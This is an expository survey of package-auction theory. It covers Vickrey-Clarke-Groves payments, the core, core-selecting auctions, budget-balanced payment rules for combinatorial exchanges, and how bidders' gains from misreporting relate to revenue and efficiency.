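# Nearly truthful core-selecting auctions and their efficiency

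## Vickrey payments and the core: what was known by 2002

A package auction, or combinatorial auction, sells several items and lets bidders bid on sets of items as well as single ones. Public bodies have used such auctions to award bus routes in London and school milk contracts in Chile, and regulators have developed them for radio spectrum. A core-selecting auction is a package auction that picks the best allocation for the submitted bids and sets payments so that no group of bidders could strike a better deal with the auctioneer. In general, it cannot make honest bidding the best strategy for every bidder, but it can keep the possible gains from dishonest bids small. The open question is whether keeping those gains small is enough for the items to go to those who value them most.

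Sellers allow package bids because some items are worth more together than apart. A telephone company may want licences for two neighbouring regions and have little use for either one alone. If the seller auctions the licences separately, the company has to bid more for each than it is worth singly, and may win only one. *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2001) reports an experiment sponsored by the US Federal Communications Commission. The firm Cybernomics gave the same randomly drawn values to one group of subjects in an item-by-item auction and to another group in a package auction. As the items became stronger complements, the share of the possible value realised in the item-by-item auction fell markedly, while the share in the package auction hardly changed. The package auction also took about three times as many rounds and raised less money. The complementarities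 were simple, and the subjects had short rounds and no expert advisers, so the result applies to real spectrum sales only with some caution.

### Truthful bidding and the VCG payments

The standard model assumes private values, meaning that each bidder knows what every package is worth to it and would not revise those values on learning what others are willing to pay. A bidder's profit is the value of the package it wins minus its payment, or zero if it wins nothing and pays nothing. An allocation is efficient if it has the highest total true value. The auctioneer sees only bids, so it can be certain of finding the efficient allocation only if the bids are true. This motivates the study of dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC) auctions, in which truthful bidding is each bidder's best choice whatever the others bid.

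*Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, published by the economist William Vickrey in 1961, describes a single-item auction in which no bidder can gain by misreporting its value. The highest sealed bid wins, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. A bidder that bids below its value cannot lower the price it pays if it wins, and it risks losing the item at a price it would gladly have paid. Bidding above its value only adds cases in which it wins at a price higher than that value. The paper also covers the sale of many identical units, where a bidder that wins two units pays the sum of its rivals' two highest rejected bids. If those are 12 and 11, it pays 23.

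Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves generalised the idea in the early 1970s, and the result, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, works for any collection of items and any package values. The auctioneer collects bids on all packages and picks the allocation with the highest total bid value. For each bidder n it then computes two numbers. Aₙ is the highest total value that the other bidders could have obtained from the items if n had stayed away. Bₙ is the total value that those others obtain in the allocation actually chosen. Bidder n pays the difference:

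pₙ = Aₙ − Bₙ

The payment is the loss that n's presence inflicts on the rest. A bidder that wins nothing inflicts none, and pays nothing.

Misreporting cannot help n. Its profit is its true value for the package it wins, plus Bₙ, minus Aₙ. Since Aₙ depends only on the other bids, n can affect its profit only through the allocation, which determines the sum of its true value and Bₙ. The auctioneer chooses the allocation that maximises this same sum, but with n's reported value in place of its true value. If n reports truthfully, the auctioneer therefore maximises n's profit, and no other report can do better. When all bids are truthful, n's profit is the highest total value with n present minus the highest total value with n absent. This difference is n's Vickrey payoff, the amount it adds to the total by taking part.

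The argument assumes that a bidder's profit is its value minus its payment and that its spending has no limit. Ausubel and Milgrom's 2001 draft gives a small counterexample with a budget. Two identical items are for sale, and a bidder values each at 5 but can spend only 6. If its rival bids 3 for one item and 7 for the pair, the budgeted bidder cannot win both, and it must bid at least 4 for a single item to win one. If the rival instead bids 3 for one item and 5 for the pair, the budgeted bidder can win the pair, but only if it bids less than 3 for a single item, because otherwise selling one item to each bidder would raise at least as much. No one bid is best in both cases, although the VCG price is below the budget in each.

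### Why no other efficient auction is truthful

Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, showed that there is little room to change the payments while keeping truthfulness. If a mechanism always picks an efficient outcome and truthful bidding is a dominant strategy, n's payment must have the form that Groves proposed, which is an amount that n's own bid cannot affect, minus Bₙ. If losers must also pay nothing and receive nothing, that amount has to equal Aₙ, so VCG is the only mechanism that qualifies.

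Their theorem allowed bidders a very wide range of possible values, perhaps wider than real bidders have. Holmstrom (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, showed that uniqueness still holds when the set of possible values is smoothly connected, meaning that one can move gradually from any member to any other without leaving the set. Convex sets meet this condition.

If a bidder's values rise gradually from zero to their true level, each small step raises its profit by the increase in the value of the package it is winning, because truthful bidding is optimal at every point. Efficiency determines which package that is, so the bidder's profit rises by the same total in any two efficient DSIC auctions. If its profit starts at zero in both auctions, the bidder ends with the same profit and makes the same payment in each.

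When a bidder's possible values have gaps, more than one payment can keep the bidder truthful. Suppose a bidder's value for an item can only be 0 or 10, and its one rival bids 3. VCG would charge the bidder 3, but any price from 3 to 10 leaves it willing to tell the truth. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) identifies the efficient mechanism that raises the most revenue when sets of values have gaps. This result doesn't help an auctioneer that cannot rule out intermediate values.

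### Three bidders and a price of zero

Day and Milgrom (2007), in *Core-Selecting Package Auctions*, illustrate VCG payments with a small example. A seller offers two identical items. Bidder 1 values the pair at 10 and a single item at zero. Bidders 2 and 3 each value one item at 10 and gain nothing from a second.

The efficient allocation gives one item each to bidders 2 and 3, for a total value of 20. Without bidder 2, the others could obtain a total value of at most 10, so A₂ is 10. In the efficient allocation the others also obtain 10, all of it bidder 3's, so B₂ is 10 and bidder 2 pays A₂ − B₂ = 0. By the same calculation, bidder 3 pays zero. The seller therefore collects nothing for the two items, although each of the three bidders would have paid 10.

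A Bayes-Nash equilibrium requires only that each bidder's strategy be best given what it knows of the others' likely values. Replacing dominant strategies with this weaker requirement does not let an efficient auction collect more on average than VCG, under the conditions of a theorem set out in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2006). If bidders draw their values independently from a smoothly connected set that includes zero, losers pay nothing, and the equilibrium allocation is always efficient, then every bidder's expected payment is the same as under VCG. An auction that collects more than VCG on average in this setting must therefore misallocate the items some of the time.

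In the example, revenue can also fall when a bidder joins or bids more. If the seller disqualifies bidder 3, bidders 1 and 2 compete for the items and the price is 10. If bidder 3 stays and values an item at x, between 0 and 10, bidder 2 pays 10 − x and bidder 3 pays nothing, so each extra unit that bidder 3 bids lowers revenue by one unit. Sellers have chances to act on this, because they often check bidders' finances and legal standing after the bids are in.

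The third fault is that a bidder can pay less by bidding under more than one name, which economists call shill bidding or false-name bidding. Suppose bidders 2 and 3 are the same player. If it bid openly for the pair, it would compete with bidder 1's offer and pay 10, but under two names it pays zero.

A bidder who should lose can also gain by using false names. In an example by Ausubel and Milgrom, bidder 1 values a pair of spectrum licences at $2 billion, and a second bidder values one licence at $0.5 billion and the pair at $1 billion. If the second bidder enters under two names, each bidding $2 billion for a single licence, it wins both and pays nothing. The licences then produce $1 billion of value instead of $2 billion. Two separate losing bidders who each value a licence at $0.5 billion could agree to do the same. VCG is therefore efficient for a fixed set of honest, separate bidders,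 but it gives people a reason to violate those conditions.

In *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions*, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004) showed that VCG is vulnerable to bids that one bidder submits under several identities, as is any package auction that always reaches an efficient outcome. They studied Internet auctions, where a bidder needs only another e-mail address to create a second identity. Spectrum auctions are less anonymous, but Day and Milgrom note that AT&T, Cingular, T-Mobile and Sprint all at times had contracts with, or stakes in, several bidding entities in the same US auction.

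The opposite distortion affects mergers. In the billion-dollar version, the original bidders 2 and 3 each value one licence at $2 billion. If they merged before the auction, their combined price would rise from zero to $2 billion. They would therefore merge only if doing so created more than $2 billion of new value, and smaller gains would be lost.

### The core

Day and Milgrom give a practical reason why zero is too low a price. The auctioneer turned away a group of bidders who offered more in total than the winners paid. Day and Milgrom ask the reader to imagine explaining that to the seller, or to the public when the seller is a government. The core, a concept from cooperative game theory, expresses this complaint as a set of inequalities.

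Let 0 denote the seller and N the set of all players. For any group S that includes the seller, let w(S) be the highest total value the group could create by trading among its own members. If S does not include the seller, it has nothing to trade, so w(S) is zero. The values in the example are as follows.

| Group trading with the seller | w |
|---|---|
| Any one bidder | 10 |
| Bidders 1 and 2, or bidders 1 and 3 | 10 |
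| Bidders 2 and 3 | 20 |
| All three | 20 |

Let πᵢ be the profit of player i, where the seller's profit is its revenue. A division of profits is in the core if the profits of all players add up to w(N) and, for every group S,

sum of πᵢ over the members of S ≥ w(S)

If the inequality fails for some group, its members could leave the auction, trade among themselves and all be better off. Economists say that such a group blocks the outcome.

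In the example the profits must sum to 20. The seller and bidders 2 and 3 can make 20 on their own, so bidder 1 gets zero. The seller and bidder 1 can make 10, so the seller must get at least 10. Written as payments, the conditions come to

p₂ + p₃ ≥ 10, with p₂ and p₃ each between 0 and 10

and the remaining inequalities add nothing. Drawn with p₂ on one axis and p₃ on the other, the core is a triangle with corners (10, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 10). The VCG payments sit at (0, 0), well outside. Revenue is smallest along the edge where the two payments sum to exactly 10.

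Ausubel and Milgrom defend the core as a competitive standard by imagining brokers who compete to hire the seller and the bidders. Each broker keeps the value its team creates minus the wages it pays. The core divisions are exactly the wages at which no broker loses money and none can make a profit. The core also always exists in an auction with one seller, because no group can object if the seller receives all of w(N). By contrast, market-clearing prices for individual items typically fail to exist when some goods are not substitutes, according to Milgrom (2007) in *Package Auctions and Exchanges*.

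Day and Milgrom proved that an efficient auction is core-selecting if and only if no bidder can ever earn more than its Vickrey payoff by splitting into several names. Any group S of bidders might all be one player, who would have a Vickrey payoff of w(N) minus w(N without S) when bidding under one name. Since all profits sum to w(N), the group's joint profit is at most that amount exactly when everybody else together gets at least w(N without S), which is the core inequality for everybody else. For bidders 2 and 3, the core caps joint profit at 20 − 10 = 10, but they earn 20 under VCG. In a core-selecting auction, a bidder whose profit under its own name is below its Vickrey payoff might still gain by splitting, but only up to that payoff.

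### When the Vickrey outcome lies in the core

Each bidder's Vickrey payoff is the most it can get in the core. If bidder n received more than w(N) − w(N without n), the others would share less than w(N without n) and could block the outcome by trading without n. Bidder n can get its full Vickrey payoff in the core, because no group can improve on the outcome where n gets that payoff, the seller gets w(N without n), and every other bidder gets zero. In the example, bidder 2 gets its Vickrey payoff of 10 at the corner where it pays nothing and bidder 3 pays 10, and bidder 3 gets its Vickrey payoff at the opposite corner.

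Each bidder can receive its Vickrey payoff in some core outcome, but sometimes no core outcome gives all bidders their Vickrey payoffs at once. Ausubel and Milgrom show that if the Vickrey outcome lies in the core, it is the core outcome that all bidders like best. If it lies outside, no core outcome is best for all bidders, and the seller's Vickrey revenue is strictly below the lowest revenue in any core outcome.

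The Vickrey outcome is in the core for every subset of the bidders if and only if the values w(S) are submodular in the bidders, meaning that a bidder never adds more to a larger group than to a smaller group contained in it. This condition fails in the example because bidder 3 adds nothing to the seller and bidder 1, who can already make 10 together, but adds 10 once bidder 2 has joined them.

Auctioneers do not observe w(S) in advance, so a condition on individual bidders is more useful. Items are substitutes for a bidder if raising the price of one item never reduces the bidder's demand for another, considering only prices at which the bidder has a single favourite package. Bidder 1 wants both items when each costs 4 but neither when the price of one rises to 7, so the items are not substitutes for bidder 1.

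Ausubel and Milgrom prove that if items are substitutes for every bidder, the group values are submodular, meaning that the larger the group, the less a new member adds. A new member who takes some items leaves fewer for the others, which affects them like a price rise on the items taken. Because the items are substitutes, each remaining item becomes more valuable to them. The others in a larger group therefore lose more value by giving up the items the newcomer takes. In the example, if bidder 1 is instead willing to pay 5 for each item separately, bidders 2 and 3 pay 5 each, the seller collects 10, and the outcome is in the core.

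The Vickrey outcome can lie in the core even when items are complements. If bidder 1 still wanted only the pair but valued it at 25, it would win, pay 20, and leave no group with cause to object. But Ausubel and Milgrom show that the outcome is certain to lie in the core only if every value function a bidder might have satisfies the substitutes condition. This result assumes that there is one unit of each item, that at least four bidders may take part, and that bidders may have additive values, for which a package is worth the sum of its parts. Under nearly the same assumptions, the substitutes condition also determines whether an extra bidder can reduce revenue, whether a bidder can profit by using false names, and whether losers can profit by colluding. Complements are the main reason to hold a package auction, so sellers lack the guarantee in the auctions where they would most want it.

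### The conflict

Ausubel and Milgrom (2002) developed an alternative to the VCG auction, a proxy auction in which each bidder reports its values to an agent. The agent then bids on the bidder's behalf round by round, always on the packages that would be most profitable at current prices. The result is in the core for the reported values, and it coincides with the VCG result when items are substitutes.

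With complements, though, no core-selecting auction can be DSIC. If truth were a dominant strategy, the auction would allocate efficiently. Since losers pay nothing in the core, its payments would then, by uniqueness, be the VCG payments, which can lie outside the core. In the example, bidders 2 and 3 must together pay at least 10 under truthful bids, so one of them, say bidder 2, pays at least 5. If bidder 2 bids 1 instead, the two still win, with bids totaling 11 against bidder 1's 10, and bidder 2 pays at most 1 because a core payment never exceeds the bid. Its deviation gain, the most it could add to its profit by changing its own bid while the others stay fixed, is therefore at least 4. Bidder 3 may reason the same way. If both bid 1, bidder 1 wins both items, and the allocation has a value of 10 instead of 20.

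## Payments as close to Vickrey as the budget allows: exchanges in 2001

An auction with one seller never runs a deficit, because the seller keeps whatever the buyers pay. An exchange has many buyers and many sellers, and a market-maker collects from the buyers and pays the sellers. In a combinatorial exchange, traders can name prices for bundles, and one trader may buy some items while selling others. VCG usually pays out more than it takes in here, which is a worse fault than low revenue. Parkes, Kalagnanam and Eso (2001), in the IBM research report *Achieving Budget-Balance with Vickrey-Based Payment Schemes in Combinatorial Exchanges*, looked for the payments closest to VCG that avoid a loss. *Games and Meta-Games* (2015) still attributed the lack of combinatorial exchanges in practice to the lack of a reasonable payment rule with good incentives.

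### Why VCG runs a deficit

Suppose a seller values an item at 3 and a buyer values it at 8. Trade creates a gain of 5, and neither can trade without the other, so each has a Vickrey payoff of 5. The buyer pays 3, the seller receives 8, and the market-maker loses 5.

With more traders, let V be the highest total gain from trade for the submitted bids, meaning the buyers' values minus the sellers' costs, and let V₋ᵢ be the highest gain with trader i left out. Trader i's Vickrey payoff, which the IBM report calls its Vickrey discount, is

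Dᵢ = V − V₋ᵢ

A buyer pays its bid minus its discount, and a seller receives its asking price plus its discount. The market-maker avoids a deficit only if the discounts add up to no more than V. If no trade is possible without some trader, that trader's Vickrey discount equals V, and a positive discount for anyone else creates a deficit. A one-sided auction avoids this problem because it gives Vickrey discounts only to the buyers, and the seller receives what remains.

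A cleverer rule cannot remove the difficulty. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied one seller and one buyer of a single object. Each knows its own value and regards the other's as an independent random draw from some interval. If the two intervals overlap and every value in them has positive probability density, no trading procedure can have a Bayes-Nash equilibrium with all of these properties:

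- the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and only then;
- each trader, knowing its own value, expects at least not to lose by taking part;
- no outsider pays a subsidy.

They also computed the smallest outside subsidy that would make efficient trade possible. When both values are uniform between 0 and 1, it averages 1/6, which equals the average gain from efficient trade.

The theorem can fail when there are gaps in the possible values, just as VCG can stop being unique. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, offering trade at a fixed price of 2 is efficient and needs no subsidy. Without gaps, some gains from trade must go unrealised. In the uniform case, the best procedure makes the trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, which captures 27/32 (about 84%) of the possible gain. The traders can achieve the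 same result in a simple game where both name a price and, if the buyer's is higher, trade halfway between. Both misreport their values in equilibrium, but no truthful procedure does better.

### Sharing out the surplus

A market designer who insists on a balanced budget and voluntary participation can keep bidding truthful by giving up some trades. Preston McAfee proposed such an exchange for a single type of item in 1992. When necessary, it leaves out the least valuable trade and uses that pair's bid and asking price as the prices for everyone else. Parkes and colleagues instead designed an exchange that always carries out the trades with the highest reported gain, and accepted that traders would have some reason to misreport. They thought participants in a real market would object if the exchange refused a trade that the bids showed to be worthwhile. They also expected traders, who have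 little information and limited time to compute, to miss many of the remaining chances to gain by misreporting.

The remaining design problem is how to divide V among the traders as discounts dᵢ. No discount may be negative or exceed the trader's Vickrey discount, and the discounts may not sum to more than V. Within these limits, the exchange picks the discounts closest to the Vickrey discounts. Which discounts are closest depends on the distance measure.

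In their example, trader 1 sells item A at a cost of 10 and trader 2 sells item B at a cost of 5. Traders 3 and 4 each want the pair, which is worth 51 to trader 3 and 40 to trader 4. The efficient trade gives both items to trader 3, with a gain of 51 − 10 − 5 = 36. If either seller is absent, the pair cannot be sold, so each seller's Vickrey discount is 36. If trader 3 is absent, the pair goes to trader 4 for a gain of 25, so trader 3's discount is 36 − 25 = 11. The three discounts total 83. VCG would collect 40 from the buyer and pay the sellers 46 and 41, a loss of 47.

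Suppose distance means the sum of the squared shortfalls, (Dᵢ − dᵢ)². A small increase in dᵢ reduces this sum at the rate 2(Dᵢ − dᵢ), so each unit of money does most good where the shortfall is largest. The optimum therefore leaves every trader that gets a discount with the same shortfall C, and gives nothing to a trader whose Vickrey discount is below C:

dᵢ = max(0, Dᵢ − C)

This is the Threshold rule, with C as small as the budget permits. If all three traders shared the shortfall of 47 equally, C would be about 15.7, more than the buyer's whole Vickrey discount of 11, so the buyer gets no discount. The sellers then divide the 36 available, which requires 2 × (36 − C) = 36, so C = 18. Each seller gets a discount of 18, so the buyer pays its full 51 and the sellers receive 28 and 23.

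Other distances give other rules. The table applies them to the example, with the discounts in the order seller 1, seller 2, buyer.

| Rule | What it minimises | Who gets a discount | Discounts | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Sum of squared shortfalls; also the largest shortfall | Everyone above a cutoff, less the cutoff | 18, 18, 0 | 18 |
| Fractional | Squared shortfalls, each divided by the Vickrey discount | Everyone, in the same proportion | 15.6, 15.6, 4.8 | 20.4 |
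| Reverse | Product of the ratios Dᵢ/dᵢ | Everyone, up to a common cap | 12.5, 12.5, 11 | 23.5 |
| Large | Shortfalls weighted by the Vickrey discount | Traders with the largest Vickrey discounts, in full | 36, 0, 0 | 36 |
| Small | Shortfalls as a share of the Vickrey discount | Traders with the smallest Vickrey discounts first | 25, 0, 11 | 36 |
| Equal | No distance | Everyone, in equal amounts | 12, 12, 12 | 24 |
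| No-Discount | No distance | Nobody (pay-as-bid) | 0, 0, 0 | 36 |

Under Large and Small the two sellers tie, and a tie-break decides which of them gets the money. Equal gives the buyer a discount of 12, which exceeds the limit. The buyer then pays 39 for items for which trader 4 had offered 40, so trader 4 and the two sellers could do better by trading without the buyer. When the discounts use up all of V, the limit prevents this, because it is then equivalent to the core inequalities for groups that leave out just one trader. Parkes and colleagues did not impose the inequalities for groups that leave out two or more traders.

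### What a trader can still gain

They call a trader's gain from deviating its residual degree of manipulation freedom. Under any rule that keeps discounts within the limit, this gain equals the shortfall Dᵢ − dᵢ.

A trader can gain at most the difference between its Vickrey discount and the discount it receives when it reports honestly. Whatever it reports, its discount is no larger than the Vickrey discount for that report, so it does no better than it would with the same report under VCG, where truthful reporting is optimal. A trader that knows the other bids can achieve this maximum. Seller 1, for example, can ask for 46, which is its cost of 10 plus its Vickrey discount of 36. The reported gain from trade is then 51 − 46 − 5 = 0, so there is no surplus to distribute as discounts, but the trade still just goes through and seller 1 receives 46. Its profit is 36, compared with 18 from an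 honest report under Threshold, so it gains 18 by deviating.

The sum of the deviation gains is therefore the sum of the Vickrey discounts minus the total discounts the exchange gives. In the example, it is 83 − 36 = 47 for every rule that spends the whole surplus and gives no participant more than their Vickrey discount. Threshold, Fractional, Reverse, Large and Small all leave a total of 47 but divide it differently among participants. Minimising the sum requires spending the whole surplus, but does not determine how to divide the surplus among participants.

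Threshold minimizes the largest deviation gain. To bring both sellers' gains below 18, the exchange would have to give each seller more than 18, and it has only 36 to distribute. Parkes and colleagues prove this result for all rules that balance the budget, never charge traders more than they bid, and never give a trader more than the Vickrey discount. This property kept Threshold of interest in later comparisons of the same rules, including *Quantifying the Strategyproofness of Mechanisms via Metrics on Payoff Distributions* (2012).

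### How much traders would misreport

The deviation gain assumes that a trader knows all the other bids. To see what a less informed trader would do, the 2001 report uses a model with one trader and one possible trade. Suppose a buyer values the trade at 50, knows only that the lowest bid that would win is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60, and bids θ below its value. Under pay-as-bid, lowering the bid slightly further saves the amount of the reduction if the bid still wins, which has probability (10 − θ)/20. It also risks losing a trade that would earn the buyer θ, with probability 1/20 per unit of the reduction. The two effects balance at θ = 5.

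Under Threshold with C = 2, the buyer pays the lower of its own bid and the lowest winning bid plus 2. Shading therefore saves money only when the lowest winning bid lies within 2 of the buyer's own, which has probability 2/20. These are also the cases where shading is most likely to lose the buyer the trade. The expected saving from shading further balances the expected loss from missed trades at θ = 2.

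How small C can be depends on the surplus. If the exchange can give this buyer an average discount of 1, the formulas in the report imply that the buyer shades by about 1.8 under Threshold, 2.4 under Fractional and 3 under Reverse. Large removes all shading once the average discount reaches 1.25 and has no effect below that. The model is only a rough guide to a market, because it holds the range of winning bids fixed, although that range depends on how much the others shade. Parkes, Kalagnanam and Eso concede in *Achieving Budget-Balance with Vickrey-Based Payment Schemes in Exchanges*, the shorter conference version of the work, that there may be no distribution of values for which this assumption holds in equilibrium.

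Their simulations used randomly generated combinatorial exchanges. Each had 50 items and 100 bundles with values, spread over 5, 10 or 20 traders. The six mixtures of traders ranged from 2 buyers and 3 sellers to 15 buyers and 5 sellers. They drew the values from four standard test distributions and ran 80 instances of each configuration. Each buyer wanted at most one bundle and each seller would sell at most one. The exchange computed the discounts separately for each instance, so the budget balanced every time.

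Every simulated buyer lowered all its bids by the same percentage, and every simulated seller raised all its asking prices by that percentage. For each percentage y, the simulation measured how much a single trader gained by misreporting by y rather than telling the truth when everyone else misreported by y. The paper treats the y with the largest gain as the equilibrium, and acknowledges that this is an approximation. In a true equilibrium, misreporting by y must also be at least as profitable as misreporting by any other percentage, but the simulation compared it only with telling the truth.

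| Rule | Misreporting at the estimated equilibrium | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| VCG (runs a deficit) | 0% | 100% |
| Large | 18% | 88% |
| Threshold | 22% | 86% |
| Fractional | 32% | 78% |
| Reverse | 44% | 64% |
| Equal | 46% | 62% |
| Small | 48% | 58% |
| No-Discount | 48% | 58% |

Efficiency is the total true gain from the trades carried out, as a percentage of the highest possible. For any given bids, Threshold and Reverse hand out the same amount of money and so leave the same total deviation gains, yet their efficiency differs by 22 percentage points. In these exchanges, the way those deviation gains were divided mattered a great deal, and their total did not explain how the rules ranked on efficiency.

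Large performed slightly better, but the report recommends Threshold. Discounts under Large are all or nothing, and a trader just below the cutoff can sometimes collect its full Vickrey discount by overbidding. Large's discounts also had a correlation of only 0.18 with the Vickrey discounts, against 0.54 for Threshold. The report therefore predicts that Large would perform less well in practice, though its traders could only shade their bids and so could not exploit the weakness.

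### From less misreporting to more efficiency

In the simulations, efficiency fell almost point for point as misreporting rose, from 100% with honest traders to 20% when everyone misreported by 80%. Much of this follows from the way the traders misreported. If buyers bid 22% too little and sellers ask 22% too much, a trade looks worthwhile only when the buyers' value exceeds the sellers' cost by more than 56%. If both sides misreport by 48%, the value has to be nearly three times the cost. But when everyone misreports by the same percentage, the ranking of two buyers who want the same items from the same sellers never changes. In an auction with one seller who accepts any price, such misreporting would not change the allocation or the efficiency. The simulations therefore measured the loss from trades that fail to happen. They could not measure the loss that matters most in a one-sided auction,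 which occurs when one bidder misreports more than another and the wrong one wins.

The report also gives a general argument, which assumes that a trader will misreport more, and more often, the more it can gain by doing so. If the amount of misreporting rises with the deviation gain at an increasing rate, in the same way for every trader, then total misreporting is smallest when the largest deviation gains are cut first, as Threshold does. The increasing rate matters because if traders instead misreported fully whenever they could gain anything, it would be better to remove the whole gain for some traders, as Large does, than to leave every trader with a moderate one.

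The second step goes from misreporting to efficiency. For bids that are closer to the truth but not fully truthful, Parkes and colleagues write that "reducing agent manipulation can only increase allocative-efficiency". This is false in general, and their own example is enough to show it. Suppose the sellers are honest, the buyer with value 51 bids 39, and the buyer with value 40 bids 38. The first buyer wins and the gain is 36. If the second buyer instead bids honestly, at 40, there is less misreporting, but the second buyer wins and the gain falls to 25.

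The same passage says that on efficiency "the picture is mixed", for a different reason. Threshold gives its discounts to the traders with the largest Vickrey discounts, whose misreports are least likely to prevent the efficient trade. In the example, either seller can raise its price by up to 36 before the trade collapses, while the buyer loses the items if it lowers its bid by more than 11. Threshold still gives all the discounts to the sellers. The conference version adds that when a trader with a large Vickrey discount does misreport enough to change the outcome, the loss is likely to be large. If seller 1 asks for 50, nothing is sold and the whole gain of 36 is lost.

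This approach relies on traders being unable to fully exploit opportunities to gain by misreporting. The 2001 paper assumes that working out a good misreport is difficult and that traders know little about one another's values. It leaves the full equilibrium analysis to future work, and economists did not directly study the link between small gains from deviating and efficiency until 2009.

*Core-Selecting Mechanisms in Electricity Markets* (Karaca and Kamgarpour, 2018) shows that core payments balance the budget of an exchange and proposes a rule that minimises the sum of deviation gains among core-selecting rules. It does not prove that approximate truthfulness leads to approximate efficiency, and still relies on the 2001 IBM report for that claim. The report has no theorem that bounds the efficiency loss by the size of the deviation gains. Its argument for the Threshold rule concerns the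 largest gain, not the sum, because in its setting the sum was the same for every rule that spent the surplus.

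## The gain from misreporting, and the payments that minimise its sum, 2002-2008

In the exchanges of 2001, every rule that distributed the whole surplus left the same total gain from misreporting, so the designer could only choose how to divide that total. An auction with one seller gives the designer more choice, because the buyers' total payment differs between core outcomes. Day and Raghavan (2005), in *Fair Payments for Efficient Allocations in Public Sector Combinatorial Auctions*, concluded that the core payments with the lowest seller revenue also minimise the bidders' total gain from misreporting, because that gain rises one for one with revenue.

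### How much one bidder can gain

Take any core-selecting auction and hold fixed the bids of everyone except bidder n. As before, w(N) is the highest total value with n taking part and bidding truthfully, and n's Vickrey payoff is

Dₙ = w(N) − w(N without n)

If n earns a profit of πₙ by bidding truthfully, its deviation gain is Dₙ − πₙ. Proving this requires showing that no misreport earns n more than Dₙ, and that n can bring its profit as close to Dₙ as it likes by misreporting.

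Suppose n submits a false bid. The auction chooses payments in the core of the submitted bids, where no bidder's profit, measured by those bids, can exceed its Vickrey payoff. VCG would give n the same package for the same bid, so n pays at least what VCG would have charged. The false bid therefore earns n no more than it would under VCG. Under VCG, no false bid earns more than a truthful one, which earns Dₙ.

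Day and Raghavan proved the limit this way and credited the 2001 report on exchanges with stating it first. Day and Milgrom derived it without mentioning VCG, by arguing that the seller and the other bidders would block any outcome that gave bidder n more than Dₙ.

To reach the limit to within a cent, n can lower its bid on every package by the same amount, Dₙ less one cent. Economists call this truncating the bid. The best allocation in which n wins something is then worth w(N) − Dₙ plus a cent. Since w(N) − Dₙ equals w(N without n), this is a cent more than the best allocation without n, so n still wins. It wins the same package as before, because the cut does not change the ranking of the allocations in which n wins something. A core payment never exceeds the bid, so n's profit is at least the amount it took off, Dₙ less a cent.

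A bidder that truncates needs to know only its Vickrey payoff. Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm (2025), in *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions*, describe another misreport that does equally well. The bidder offers its VCG price for the package it would win with a truthful bid, and nothing for any other package, so it has to know which package that is.

The same result in terms of payments is

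deviation gain of n = pₙ − qₙ

where pₙ is what n pays when it bids truthfully and qₙ is its VCG payment for the same bids. The formula contains nothing about how the auction would set payments for other bids. Whatever the rule, n can push its bid down until the auction has no room left to charge it more. A designer can therefore compare payment rules one set of bids at a time, without working out how each rule responds to every possible lie.

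### Why the least revenue leaves the least to gain

The bidders' gains from misreporting add up to their total payments minus their total VCG payments. The VCG payments depend on the bids and not on the payment rule, so within the core the sum of the gains is smallest exactly when revenue is smallest. Revenue and the bidders' profits add up to w(N), so minimising revenue also maximises the bidders' total profit. The auction therefore picks minimum-revenue core payments. Day and Raghavan state the result for any set of allowed payments that never go below the VCG payments, of which the core is one case. The result does not help choose payments in an exchange that balances its budget, because total payments there are always zero.

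In the example with two items, bidder 1 bids 10 for the pair, and bidders 2 and 3 each bid 10 for one item and win. Their VCG payments are zero, so each winner's gain from misreporting equals its payment in the core-selecting auction.

| Payments by bidders 2 and 3 | Their deviation gains | Sum of gains |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 10 |
| 3 and 7 | 3 and 7 | 10 |
| 8 and 8 | 8 and 8 | 16 |
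| 10 and 10 (pay-as-bid) | 10 and 10 | 20 |

If bidder 2 pays 3 and bidder 3 pays 7, bidder 3 could bid one cent instead of 10, still win, and pay at most a cent. Bidder 2 could do the same and save almost 3. The total gain from misreporting is 10 for every pair of payments that sums to 10, so it does not help to choose between payments of 5 each and payments of 3 and 7. The designers of spectrum auctions added a second rule to make that choice.

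The formula gives the most a bidder could gain if it knew all the other bids and those bids did not change. Real bidders know less. If bidder 2 lowers its bid to 1, expecting bidder 3 to bid 10, and bidder 3 bids 8, their bids total 9 and bidder 1 wins both items. The risk of such a mistake makes misreporting less attractive than it would be if bidders knew all the other bids.

With payments of 5 and 5, either winner can add almost 5 to its profit by misreporting alone. The two cannot gain jointly, because they must pay at least 10 between them to beat bidder 1. The sum of 10 therefore measures the strength of the individual incentives to misreport, not the amount the bidders could take from the seller.

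Day and Milgrom defend this use of deviation gains by arguing that the usual theory of incentives describes people's behaviour imperfectly, and that a designer should weigh truthfulness against revenue and other aims instead of putting it first. They add that a profitable misreport may be so hard to find that many participants prefer to report honestly. Their example is the algorithm that matched American doctors to hospital posts until 1998. Doctors could in principle gain by misreporting their preferences, but few could gain anything, and trying was risky. The comparison is loose, since a single doctor among thousands has little influence on the result, while in the two-item auction a winner can save its entire payment.

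Holding the auction in several rounds does not further reduce the gains from misreporting. Day and Milgrom point out that a sealed-bid auction can reproduce the deviation gains of any other mechanism.

### Payments that are only bidder-optimal

Day and Milgrom's theorem uses a weaker standard than minimising the sum of deviation gains. They call a core outcome bidder-optimal if no other core outcome gives some bidder more profit without giving another less. They say that a core-selecting auction provides optimal incentives if, for every set of true values, no other core-selecting auction reduces some bidder's deviation gain without increasing another's. They prove that a core-selecting auction provides optimal incentives if and only if it chooses a bidder-optimal outcome for every set of values.

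A bidder's gain is Dₙ − πₙ, and Dₙ is the same in every core-selecting auction, so lowering some bidders' gains without raising anyone's means raising some bidders' profits without lowering anyone's. Day and Milgrom's theorem compares gains bidder by bidder. The result about the sum is Day and Raghavan's corollary, though later papers, including the one by Prasad and colleagues, often credit Day and Milgrom with it as well.

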